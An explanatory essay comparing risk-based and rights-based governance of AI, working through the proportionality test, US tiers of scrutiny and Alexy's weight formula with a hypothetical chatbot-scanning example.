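# Risk-based and rights-based governance of AI: what the proportionality test can settle

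## Two ways of governing AI and where they conflict

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence use two approaches, often together. A risk-based approach scales duties to the likelihood and severity of harm across a population. A rights-based approach gives each person protections that hold whatever the overall level of risk. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is risk-based in its method, sorting AI systems into tiers from prohibited to unregulated, although its stated aims include protecting fundamental rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, leans towards the rights-based approach. The two approaches usually support the same measures, but they conflict when a measure reduces total harm by interfering with people who pose no danger.

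### Risks, rights and interferences

Risk, in the technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write out the simplest way of combining them. List the harmful events that could happen, multiply the probability P(E) of each event E by its severity s(E), and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

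Multiplying probability by severity turns a 30% chance of losing 1,000 units into an expected loss of 300. A regulator using this formula succeeds by achieving aggregate risk reduction, which means lowering the total expected harm to everyone affected, regardless of who gains or loses. A known weakness of the formula is that a catastrophic but very unlikely harm can come out as a small number. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour considering severity first and probability afterwards.

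A right is a person's claim against the state, and sometimes against companies, to receive certain treatment or to be spared it. A measure that limits a protected right is called an interference, and it violates the right only if it cannot be justified. For example, police who open a suspect's letters under a warrant interfere with the suspect's privacy but may be acting lawfully. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, meaning that no public benefit can justify limiting them. Privacy and freedom of expression, the rights that AI oversight affects most often, are not absolute.

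The two approaches give a regulator different work. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers offered it as a remedy for over-regulation and a better way to allocate resources. Following the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry writes that the regulator must decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, then assess the risks, sort them into categories, and assign staff and powers to the categories. The first two decisions are value judgments. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) defines a rights-based rule as one that applies whatever the level of risk. Under such a rule, the regulator asks whether a particular person received what she is legally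 entitled to, such as access to her own data, and if not, what justified the refusal.

Lawyers often treat compliance with rights as a yes-or-no question and risk as a matter of degree. Dunn and De Gregorio draw this contrast in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that an activity either respects a fundamental right or breaches it, and concludes that rights fit badly into a scheme of degrees. This seems only half right. Although the verdict is binary, much of what goes into it is a matter of degree, since EU courts measure how serious an interference is before they rule on it, as Gasiola and colleagues point out.

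Rights have no common unit of measurement. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Yet an EU court has ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. Few people would think the Commission may make more such transfers as long as it pays €400 each time, which suggests that a right adds a limit to the calculation of harm, one that compensation does not remove.

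### Where the two approaches agree

A diagnostic system that misses fewer tumours is desirable under both the risk-based and the rights-based approach, because it lowers expected harm across all patients and protects each patient's life and bodily integrity.

Risk-based and rights-based approaches can also agree in enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection inside the EU's own institutions, now also supervises their AI systems under the AI Act. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026), a speech by the head of that office to members of the European Parliament, describes a voluntary survey of potentially high-risk systems across the EU administration. The survey found most of them in two areas, employment and the field that EU law calls freedom, security and justice, and the office is using the results to set priorities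 for supervision. A mistaken decision in those areas can cost someone a job or their liberty, so sorting by risk led the supervisor to roughly the same priorities as a focus on rights would have. The office nonetheless keeps its data protection and AI supervision work in separate units.

The two approaches can also conflict in medicine. Ebers cites evidence that some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are much more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Counting harm favours the opaque systems, but a patient who believes she is owed an explanation of her diagnosis loses something that accuracy figures don't measure. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer accept such a risk if the benefits outweigh it, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

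### An invented example: the scanner

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. The company scans everyone's conversations. The scanner catches 80% of those planning violence and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Planning violence | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 99,999 | 100,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,201 |
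| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Of roughly 100,800 flags, 800 are right, or 0.8%. The rest are false positives, harmless people flagged as dangerous. The scanner is reasonably good, since a planner is 800 times as likely to trigger it as an innocent user is. But innocent users outnumber planners by almost 100,000 to one, so even a tiny share of them is far more people than a large share of the planners. For half the flags to be right, the error rate among innocent users would have to be 125 times lower, at 0.0008%.

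Someone who reasons from risk looks at the totals, which are fairly good. Before the scan, a user picked at random had a one in 100,000 chance of being a planner. After a flag, the chance is one in 126, and the flagged users, a thousandth of the population, include four-fifths of the planners. Suppose that one planner in 100 would go on to kill one person, and that a flag always leads to prevention. The scanner then averts eight deaths, with about 12,500 false positives for each. If a false positive means that a moderator skims a conversation and closes the file, the harm looks small compared with the deaths averted. If it means armed police at the door, some of those visits will injure people, and the scanner may do more harm than it prevents. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each also takes 16,800 hours, or about ten full-time employees for a year.

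So the risk-based approach also provides its own grounds for objecting to a crude scanner. But it doesn't account for the harm falling on people who did nothing to cause it, unless the regulator includes this in the severity scores. Ebers, who generally defends risk-based regulation, concedes that because it deals in society-wide trade-offs, it can disregard even immense harm to an individual.

A rights-based reading starts with one of the 99,999 people wrongly flagged. She has planned nothing, and the only ground for suspecting her is a signal that is wrong more than 99 times in 100. Does that justify a stranger reading her conversations, or the police learning her name? Saving eight lives is a reason to do so, but justifying it to her also requires showing that the scan works and that nothing milder would have worked as well. Arguably the interference starts before any flag, since the software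 goes through the conversations of all 100 million users. These objections don't automatically rule out the scanner, because the eight people who would have died had a right to life, and a state that ignores a known danger to them may be failing in its own duty.

Even the 0.1% figure depends on which event is measured, in this case a single scan. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a probability means little until someone specifies the event, because harm may be rare in a single interaction but near certain to occur somewhere during the year. If the company scanned every month and the errors fell at random each time, about 1.2 million innocent users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. A company that wants a reassuring number will quote the 0.1%. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of selection "risk hacking", and they worry about it because the AI Act leaves much of the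 risk assessment to the firms whose obligations depend on the result.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Both camps say they want proportionate rules, but they can mean different things by this. In one sense, called regulatory proportionality, a rule is proportionate when the burdens on regulated firms match the risk their products pose. In the other sense, a limit on a person's right is proportionate when whoever imposes it can justify it. Courts check this with the proportionality test, a sequence of four questions about legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing.

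The AI Act uses the word mainly in the first sense. Ebers connects the Act's promise of "proportionate and effective" rules to the EU treaties, which require lawmakers to go no further than their objectives require and to keep financial and administrative burdens in proportion to those objectives. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, examined the Commission's original proposal and reached what he calls a paradoxical conclusion, that the risk levels served less to manage risk than to stop a very broad definition of AI from bringing harmless software under the law. The European Union kept the phrase "risk-based approach" when it amended the Act in July 2026.

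Discussions of proportionality in this first sense have since adopted the vocabulary of the court test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies suitability, necessity and balancing to the safety tests that developers of the most advanced models must run. Several contributors work at the Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Under the paper's approach, a test is necessary if no other test would be at least as informative and burden the developer less. The paper illustrates this with three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest points the model at the vulnerable code, so it is reassuring if the model fails, but success proves little. The most realistic is also the most expensive. A regulator could ask for the cheap test first and require a more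 expensive one only if there are signs of danger. This is sensible advice, but "intrusiveness" here means disruption to a developer's business, its infrastructure or its users' experience, so people's privacy is not part of the balancing.

The two meanings of proportionality overlap because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a heavy enough rule can interfere with a company's rights in the strict sense. This makes it easy to switch between the meanings, which causes much confusion in AI policy. Suppose a legislature requires the invented scanner only from chatbots with more than 50 million users, and scanning costs a cent per user. An official can truthfully call that duty proportionate to the risk after showing only that it is affordable and targets the firms that matter, but this does not answer the woman who was falsely flagged. The confusion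 can also run the other way. A two-person start-up may complain that a duty to let users see and delete their stored chats is disproportionate. It may be right about the burden, but the duty limits no user's rights and so needs no justification to users.

The EU's data protection authorities separated the two senses most clearly in May 2014. Meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, they adopted a statement on risk that their chair, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent to the US State Department. The authorities wrote that a person's rights to see, correct or erase data and to object to its use hold regardless of risk. Compliance requirements, however, vary with risk. A firm whose data processing is small and simple can keep less documentation and carry out fewer formal assessments, and the authorities aim their enforcement at the areas of greatest risk. They also excluded the firm's own interests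 from the estimate of risk and considered them in a separate balancing step.

Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act differently. They argue that a system's purpose affects its classification, so a good enough purpose can move the system to a lower tier even though the interference stays just as serious. They may well be right about the Act, but if so, the tier alone no longer shows whether a system does little harm or does a great deal of harm for a good purpose.

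### Non-negotiable rights and finite resources

Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) wrote the best-known statement against risk-based AI rules, *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, for the campaign group Access Now. It came out shortly before the Commission published its proposal, and EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, republished it. They argue that risk assessment suits a company examining its own operations, but the EU's plan would have companies weigh those operational risks against other people's rights, which are "non-negotiable". They also argue that companies have every motive to play down the danger. In their view, no safeguard can make some uses acceptable, including remote biometric identification and software that guesses a person's gender, so these should be banned and even the label "high-risk" is wrong for them. For every other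 application, they wanted a human rights impact assessment, with the burden of proof on whoever builds or deploys the system.

The campaigners have kept to their position since. Amnesty International's joint statement *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (November 2025), which Access Now also signed, called on the Commission to reaffirm "rights-based digital governance". In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and its partners objected that the latest amendments weaken the AI Act and make it normal to reopen settled protections.

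Taken literally, "non-negotiable" is too strong, because most rights admit justified limits. Even the GDPR, which Hidvegi and colleagues hold up as the model, lets a company process personal data for its own legitimate interests if the processing passes a balancing test. They could still defend the narrower claim that a right does not lapse because the risk is low, and that a net benefit is not enough to override it. They also allow some risk assessment once the rights assessment is complete, so their position is closer to the authorities' 2014 statement than their title suggests.

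Regulators answer that they cannot monitor everything. The OECD's *Way forward*, a chapter of advice to governments on simplifying regulation, recommends matching inspections and paperwork to risk, because a local bookshop does not pose the same danger to the public as a nuclear plant. Ebers, whose research had support from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, also lists effective use of scarce resources among the approach's strengths. The OECD acknowledges that risk-based enforcement works only where the public will accept "less-than-complete" protection from harm.

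The limited number of inspectors is a strong reason to send them where the risk is highest. But this determines only the order of inspections, not what the law requires. A bookshop that no inspector visits still may not turn customers away because of their race. Campaigners can reply that a right nobody enforces is worth little, and that a mistaken "low-risk" label may keep inspectors away for years. The OECD's suggestion that authorities keep some inspections random partly addresses this concern. The argument is weaker when the inspections are of people. Police time is also limited, and the scanner directs it to particular private conversations, but a shortage of officers does not justify opening them.

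Oversight of AI systems raises three conflicts of this kind. The first concerns monitoring. When a company watches its chatbot's users and reports some of them to the police, the safety of possible victims conflicts with the privacy of all users. The second concerns screening what a system says. A filter that blocks instructions for poisoning someone may also block the answer to a nurse who asks which dose is lethal. The third concerns restricting what a system can do and who may use it. A security researcher can lose access to a tool because someone else might have misused it.

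## The proportionality test, step by step

The proportionality test began as a limit on the police. A Prussian code of 1794 told the police to take the measures necessary for public peace, security and order, without listing them. In 1882 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court rejected a Berlin police order that capped building heights near the Kreuzberg, a hill with a war monument, to protect the view. The court held that the police could act against dangers but not for aesthetic reasons. In later cases it also checked whether a measure against a real danger had gone further than necessary.

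After the Second World War, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to legislatures as well. Its Pharmacy judgment of 1958 concerned a Bavarian law that let officials refuse a licence for a new pharmacy if the existing ones met demand. Bavaria feared that too much competition would make pharmacists careless. The court answered that the state could regulate how pharmacists sell medicines, which would protect patients without keeping anyone out of the profession.

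The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) lets states interfere with privacy or expression only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society" for certain aims, such as public safety. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that this means a measure must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. The measure need not be indispensable, but being useful is not enough. The court also deferred to national authorities by allowing them a "margin of appreciation", and accepted Britain's seizure of a handbook that gave schoolchildren advice about sex. The court often considers suitability, necessity and balancing together, while German and Canadian courts consider them in order.

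Section 1 of Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits only limits on rights that the state can "demonstrably" justify in a free and democratic society. The Supreme Court of Canada turned that requirement into a sequence of questions in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). In the European Union, Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, contains the whole test. A limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, be proportionate and necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others. EU laws on AI must themselves meet this standard.

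### Who has to prove what

The person challenging a measure must first show that it limits one of her rights. The state must then point to a law that authorises the measure and is clear enough for people to know how it applies to them. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian cases, notes that an agency's internal guidelines do not count as law for this purpose.

From then on, the state bears the burden of proof. In *Oakes* the court chose the civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not, but said judges should apply it rigorously. It wanted "cogent and persuasive" evidence of what would happen with the limit and without it, and of the alternatives legislators had. Canadian courts have since become more flexible. They expect scientific evidence where it exists, but accept reason and logic where the science is inconclusive or unobtainable.

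The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a ban that kept most outsiders out of Newfoundland and Labrador early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the American Society of International Law, the court found that the ban limited the right to move within Canada but was justified, given the grave uncertainty at the time. If the province had needed firm proof that the ban would save lives, it would probably have lost. Finding evidence of harm that has not yet happened is a general difficulty in applying the test.

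### The four steps

To show a legitimate aim, the state must name a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right. Most governments can do this, because they can usually connect a law to safety, health or the rights of others. Saving money is generally not enough in Canada, although the Supreme Court has accepted a severe fiscal crisis as a justification. A government also cannot defend an old law with a purpose it thought of later.

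The aim must also be specific, since the remaining steps depend on it. If a government defines its aim as "public safety", almost any measure will contribute to it. Canadian courts reject an aim that merely describes the measure, such as "having every conversation scanned", because no alternative could achieve it. In a 2026 case, Quebec had interrupted the redrawing of its electoral map, saying it wanted to help regions with shrinking populations. Mondaq's *Interrupting the work of independent boundaries commissions found to be unconstitutional* reports that the majority of the Supreme Court found this aim too imprecise. The majority also could not see why saving certain districts required Quebec to stop the process for all of them.

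Suitability requires a causal link between the measure and the aim. The Canadian court has called this requirement "not particularly onerous". The government needs to show only that the measure may reasonably help, even if not in every case. The hypothetical scanner from the previous section, which catches 800 of 1,000 people planning violence, passes easily, and so would one that caught only eight. Measures fail here mainly when they rest on a mistaken inference or have little to do with the stated aim.

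At the necessity step, the state must show that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Governments often fail here because they have not examined the alternatives, or will not say what they found. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising. The government had studied milder options but refused to disclose the results, and the court would not assume that a partial ban would have failed. The Department of Justice Canada lists other useful evidence, such as consultation with the people affected and the practice of other countries.

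Balancing compares the good the measure does with the damage to the right. In the earlier steps, a court takes the aim as given and examines only the means, so a measure could pass them even if it ruined many lives for a small gain. To balance, courts use evidence about effects, but they also have to judge how much a right matters. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has proposed a formula for this step, but Petersen argues in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality* that Alexy's theory only partly fits the German court's decisions.

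Canadian laws rarely fail only at the balancing step. The Department of Justice Canada identifies one such case in the Supreme Court, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016). Parliament had let judges impose stricter conditions on people convicted of sexual offences against children, including those who had offended before the law changed. The court accepted a retroactive restriction on internet use because technology had created new dangers that the old law did not cover. It rejected a retroactive ban on contact with children because the government had shown little benefit from applying the ban to past offenders, and increasing a punishment after the offence was seriously unfair.

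### Why "equally effective" weakens the necessity step

A less intrusive measure is often slightly less effective. Suppose the chatbot company scanned only the one million users whom somebody had reported, instead of all 100 million, and still caught 790 of the planners.

| | Scan everyone | Scan reported users |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 million | 1 million |
| Planners caught | 800 | 790 |
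| Innocent people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Deaths averted | 8 | 7.9 |

The narrower scan spares 99 million people and achieves almost the same result. But it catches ten fewer planners, so it is not equally effective, and on a literal reading scanning everyone is "necessary". A government can nearly always make this argument, because an intrusive measure usually catches someone a milder one would miss. On this reading, the necessity step rules out only intrusions that add nothing.

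In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the judges disagreed about whether a less restrictive measure would work well enough. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and stored the photographs in a database, which it searched with facial recognition software to catch identity thieves. The Hutterites, a Christian farming community, believe that the Bible forbids them to have their pictures taken. They proposed licences without photographs, marked as invalid for identification. Four of the seven judges held that any exemption would weaken the protection against identity theft, and that the province therefore had no adequate alternative. The dissenters answered that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and were already missing from the database, so exempting a few hundred Hutterites would hardly change its usefulness.

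The majority in that case asked whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". This wording seems better than "equally effective" because it lets a judge reject the full scan even though the alternative would miss ten planners. But the judge must then decide how much effectiveness the state should give up, which depends on how much the right is worth. That means the judge has begun balancing without saying so, which may be one reason so few Canadian laws fail at the balancing step itself.

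Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, finds a similar ambiguity in American law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The majority justices thought the government could protect the honour of medals by other means, but their opinions did not make clear whether those means had to work equally well. Jackson suspects they found criminal punishment too severe for its small extra benefit. If so, an explicit balancing step would have made their real reason clear.

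Moving the decision to balancing solves the problem only if the court compares the full scan with the narrower one. The full scan saves an expected 0.1 more lives, but the company reads the conversations of 99 million more people and wrongly flags 99,000 more. If the court instead weighs eight lives against the privacy of 100 million people, it leaves out the narrower scan. A court could reasonably think that eight lives justify some scanning and still find it disproportionate to extend the narrower scan to everyone.

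There is also an argument for leniency. Justice Abella, dissenting in *Hutterian Brethren*, remarked that a law could be proportionate on balance even if it was not the mildest available. Jackson adds that a legislature may never replace a law that a court has struck down. If the excess intrusion is small and the aim very important, losing the whole law could be worse than keeping it.

### *Oakes*, from arrest to judgment

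Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and later found $619.45 in cash on him. He told them that he had bought ten vials for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, once the prosecution proved possession, the court had to presume that he intended to traffic and convict him on that basis unless he proved otherwise. Possession with intent to traffic carried up to life imprisonment, compared with a maximum of seven years for possession alone.

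The Supreme Court of Canada began with the right to be presumed innocent. Under section 8, a judge would have to convict an accused person who raised a reasonable doubt about his guilt but failed to prove his innocence on the balance of probabilities. This plainly interfered with the right, so the government had to justify it.

The aim of section 8 was to reduce drug trafficking by making traffickers easier to convict. The court accepted that this aim was important enough to limit a right, and thought this largely self-evident. The law failed at the suitability step because possessing a very small amount of a drug does not support the conclusion that someone means to sell it, so the presumption could label ordinary users as traffickers. The court declared section 8 to be of no force without ruling on necessity or balancing.

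If the court had continued, it would have met the usual problem at the necessity step. The obvious alternative was to make prosecutors prove intent from the quantity, the packaging or the cash. The Ontario Court of Appeal had already observed that when the drugs do point to trafficking, a jury can draw that conclusion without a statutory presumption. Parliament could also have limited the presumption to large quantities. Either option would probably convict fewer traffickers, so a strict reader could call it less effective. A judge would then have to weigh the extra convictions gained through the presumption against the risk of life imprisonment for people who had never sold anything. The law would surely have failed the balancing step, because a system that convicts people despite reasonable doubt gives up most of what the presumption of innocence protects.

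The court later moved this argument to a different step of the test. In *R. v. Laba* (1994), it held that a presumption can be suitable if it is a logical way of pursuing the law's aim, even when the proven fact does not point to the presumed one. According to the Department of Justice Canada, judges now wait until the final step to consider whether the one fact points to the other. Under the later rule, section 8 might well pass the step it failed in 1986.

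The hypothetical scanner is suitable for finding people who are planning violence, but only 0.8% of its flags are correct. A law that presumed every flagged user was planning violence would therefore repeat the error of section 8.

### Absolute rights and the essence of a right

Some interferences never reach the balancing step. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport a terrorism suspect to Tunisia, where he faced a real risk of torture. Britain intervened to argue that the European Court of Human Rights should weigh that risk against the danger he posed to the public. The court refused because the ban on torture is absolute. Courts still have to decide what counts as torture or inhuman treatment, and much of the argument about absolute rights is about that question.

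Under the essence requirement in Article 52(1), governments may limit a non-absolute right such as privacy, but they may not abolish it in substance. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court examined a law that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, but not what they said. It found the essence intact but still struck the law down as disproportionate.

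It is hard to say where the essence of a right begins. If a court identifies it only by weighing the severity of the interference against the reasons for it, the essence adds nothing to balancing. A fixed core gives real protection, but judges have to define it without considering the benefits of interfering with it. *Schrems* comes closer to the fixed core, since the court protected the content of private messages from general access whatever the security gain.

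### Tiers of scrutiny in the United States

American courts usually start by deciding how demanding a standard the government must meet. They choose among three standards, called tiers of scrutiny, based on the kind of right or discrimination involved.

| Tier | The aim must be | The measure must be | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Legitimate | Rationally related to the aim | Economic regulation |
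| Intermediate | Important | Substantially related to the aim | Sex discrimination |
| Strict | Compelling | Narrowly tailored to the aim | Race discrimination, most limits on the content of speech |

The choice of standard often settles the case. Under rational basis review, the challenger has to rule out every plausible justification, and the government nearly always wins. Under strict scrutiny, the government bears the burden and usually loses. Law & Liberty's *Building the Tiers of Judicial Review* contrasts an income tax with higher rates for the rich, which needs very little justification, with racial discrimination, which needs an extremely persuasive one.

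Clear rules make the law more predictable. A US legislature that restricts speech because of its content knows in advance that it will probably lose in court, and a police officer can apply a rule more easily than a balancing test. But clear rules can permit harsh results. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that the police could arrest and jail a mother for a seat belt offence with a maximum fine of $50. Instead of asking whether each arrest was reasonable, the Court chose a simple rule that officers may arrest anyone they have good grounds to believe has committed an offence.

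The tiers also allow judges to leave important reasons unstated. Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step, so a law that serves a compelling aim with narrowly tailored means survives however much damage it does. Jackson criticises *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) on this ground. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist organisations, even when the support consisted of teaching them to use international law peacefully. The majority did not clearly explain how such teaching would help terrorism in the way money would, and in Jackson's view it may have thought security more important than this speech. A proportionality test would have required the majority to defend that judgment openly.

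Jackson, a law professor at Harvard, wants American courts to use proportionality more, though not everywhere. She argues that the test's fixed order of questions makes judges' disagreements easier to follow and shows legislatures how to repair a law. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling videos of animal cruelty because it covered too much. A court using the Canadian test would probably have reached the same result, but it would also have told Congress whether preventing cruelty can ever justify limiting speech. In *American Rights Jurisprudence Through Canadian Eyes*, Sigalet counts Jackson, the legal scholar Jamal Greene and Justice Stephen Breyer among the prominent supporters of proportionality.

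Opponents reply that balancing gives judges too much freedom to replace the legislature's choices with their own. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* answers Greene and argues that the doctrine may be a poor fit for the United States. Jackson herself concedes some of the practical objections. The US Constitution has no general clause like section 1 of the Canadian Charter, and so many American courts can review laws that they might apply a flexible test inconsistently. She also accepts firm presumptions for free speech, because judges who have to weigh each case afresh may give way to political pressure in a crisis.

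The objection from the text is weaker than it looks, because it also applies to the tiers. National Review reports an essay by Joel Alicea and John Ohlendorf, who argue that the tiers have no basis in the Constitution's text or original meaning. The tiers are also less orderly than the table suggests. Mathews and Stone Sweet, in *All Things in Proportion?*, describe American rights law as a tangle of balancing tests and categorical rules. Predictability is therefore a good argument for keeping a clear rule where one exists, such as the presumption against censorship, but not for keeping the whole system.

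### Public authorities and companies

The proportionality test binds public authorities in Europe and Canada. The European Convention binds states, and the EU Charter binds the EU's institutions and its member states when they implement EU law. Canada's Charter applies only where there is government action. If a chatbot company scans conversations entirely on its own initiative, a user cannot simply take it to court for failing the four steps.

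The test still applies to companies indirectly. If a statute orders them to scan, the user can challenge the statute, and the government must justify it. She can also argue that the state has failed in its duty to protect her privacy from the company. Legislatures can go further and use ordinary law to require companies to weigh risks against rights, as the EU has done for some. The case is harder when officials urge a company to scan but no law requires it. The user may then have trouble finding a government measure to challenge, even though the company would not have acted without the pressure.

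## Alexy's formula for weighing rights and risks

Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at Kiel University whom JuriNews' *In Memoriam* (2026) ranks among the world's most influential jurists, tried to show that judges have rational standards for balancing. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought they had none and decided arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy wrote balancing as a fraction, with the right on top and the reasons for limiting it underneath.

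### Rights as principles

Alexy argued in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that legal norms are either rules or principles. A speed limit is a rule because a driver either obeys it or breaks it. A principle requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. On this theory, constitutional rights are principles. Freedom of expression requires as much free expression as possible, but it competes with other principles, such as public safety, which must also be achieved as far as possible.

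In Alexy's theory, the suitability and necessity steps rule out avoidable losses. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits. Shoppers might have mistaken the rabbits for chocolate, but the court found that a label would have protected shoppers equally well. Balancing begins when one principle can gain only if another loses.

Alexy proposed two laws of balancing. Under the substantive law, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Under the epistemic law, the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its underlying premises must be.

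### The formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, combined the two laws in what he called the weight formula:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The numerator describes the right that a measure limits, and the denominator describes the principle that the measure serves. I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right. I₂ is the damage that the other principle would suffer if the state did not interfere. W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning the importance of each principle apart from the case at hand. Alexy gave the right to life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes, but he thought many principles weigh the same, and equal weights cancel out. R₁ and R₂ measure how reliable the premises on each side are.

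| Factor | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity (I) and abstract weight (W) | Light: 1 | Moderate: 2 | Serious: 4 |
| Reliability (R) | Not evidently false: 1/4 | Plausible: 1/2 | Certain: 1 |

The right prevails if the result W is above 1, the competing principle prevails if W is below 1, and the two are tied if W is exactly 1.

One of Alexy's examples concerned the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression (4). The first insult belonged to a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth, and the court thought it did moderate harm at most (2). Expression therefore prevailed, by 4/2 = 2. The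 court considered the harm from the second insult serious (4) because it publicly humiliated a disabled man. The two sides were therefore tied, and the court let the damages for this insult stand.

### The scanner in numbers

The hypothetical scanner from the first section averts an expected eight deaths by reading the conversations of 100 million chatbot users. Suppose a judge considers the loss of privacy moderate (2), because human moderators open only the flagged conversations. The loss is also certain (1), since the software will definitely read everything. Eight deaths are serious (4), but the company's figures are only plausible (1/2). If the abstract weights are equal, the result is:

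(2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 1

This is a tie. If the company had tested the scanner only on conversations its own staff had made up, the judge might lower the reliability to 1/4. The result would then be 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2, and privacy would prevail. If independent trials had confirmed the figures, the result would be 2/4 = 1/2, and safety would prevail.

Each value on Alexy's scales is twice the one below it, so one step down in evidence cancels one step up in seriousness. A serious danger that is merely plausible counts the same as a moderate danger that is certain. Many of the formula's results depend on this equivalence, which comes entirely from the numbers Alexy assigned to the grades.

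Abstract weights can also break the tie. If the judge gives life a weight of 4 and privacy a weight of 2, the first calculation becomes (2 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 1/2, and safety prevails even though the evidence about the scanner is unchanged.

### What follows from a tie

According to Alexy, the constitution neither requires nor forbids the measure in a tie, so a court should accept whichever choice the state makes. Alexy used such ties to answer critics who feared that his theory would let constitutional courts decide everything.

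Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, applied this to a 1994 German ruling on the criminal ban on cannabis. The Federal Constitutional Court found that science could not establish how dangerous cannabis was, and upheld the ban. The calculation is the same as for the scanner. The ban caused a moderate and certain loss of liberty, and the legislature's belief in a serious danger was plausible, so W = 1. But Judge Sommer, who dissented, thought the danger was minor, and Alexy treated this as equally plausible. A light danger gives W = 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4, which makes the ban unconstitutional.

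When two incompatible premises are equally plausible, Alexy let the legislature choose which one to act on. He argued on democratic grounds that parliaments could hardly legislate on commerce, security or the environment if they could limit rights only on the basis of proven facts. The legal scholars Klatt and Schmidt objected that this leaves the legislature too much freedom to classify dangers as it likes. They have a point, since a government that wants to ban something can usually find a plausible argument that the danger is serious.

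The fraction itself does not require a tie to favour the government. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that the usual definition of balancing gives the government the benefit of the doubt, and that who should have it is a question of substance. A constitution could just as well require the gain to exceed the loss, and the scanner would then fail. Alexy's democratic argument also covers only legislatures. A chatbot company that scans on its own initiative has no mandate from voters, so it needs another reason to resolve the tie in favour of scanning.

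### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose the company adds that the scanner might stop someone who is using the chatbot to design a pathogen that could kill millions. The evidence is thin, but nobody can rule this out, so the claim's reliability is 1/4. Millions of deaths and eight deaths are both "serious" on the three-point scale, so both receive a 4. The result is again 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2, and privacy prevails by the same margin.

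Alexy also offered a finer scale that divides each of the three grades into three. Its nine values double at each step, from 1 for a very light interference to 256 for a very serious one. He chose doubling because he thought a right should become harder and harder to override as the interference with it grows. His example was life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, where the prisoner's freedom has a weight of 256/1 = 256. If the values ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted instead of dividing, the weight would be only 9 − 1 = 8.

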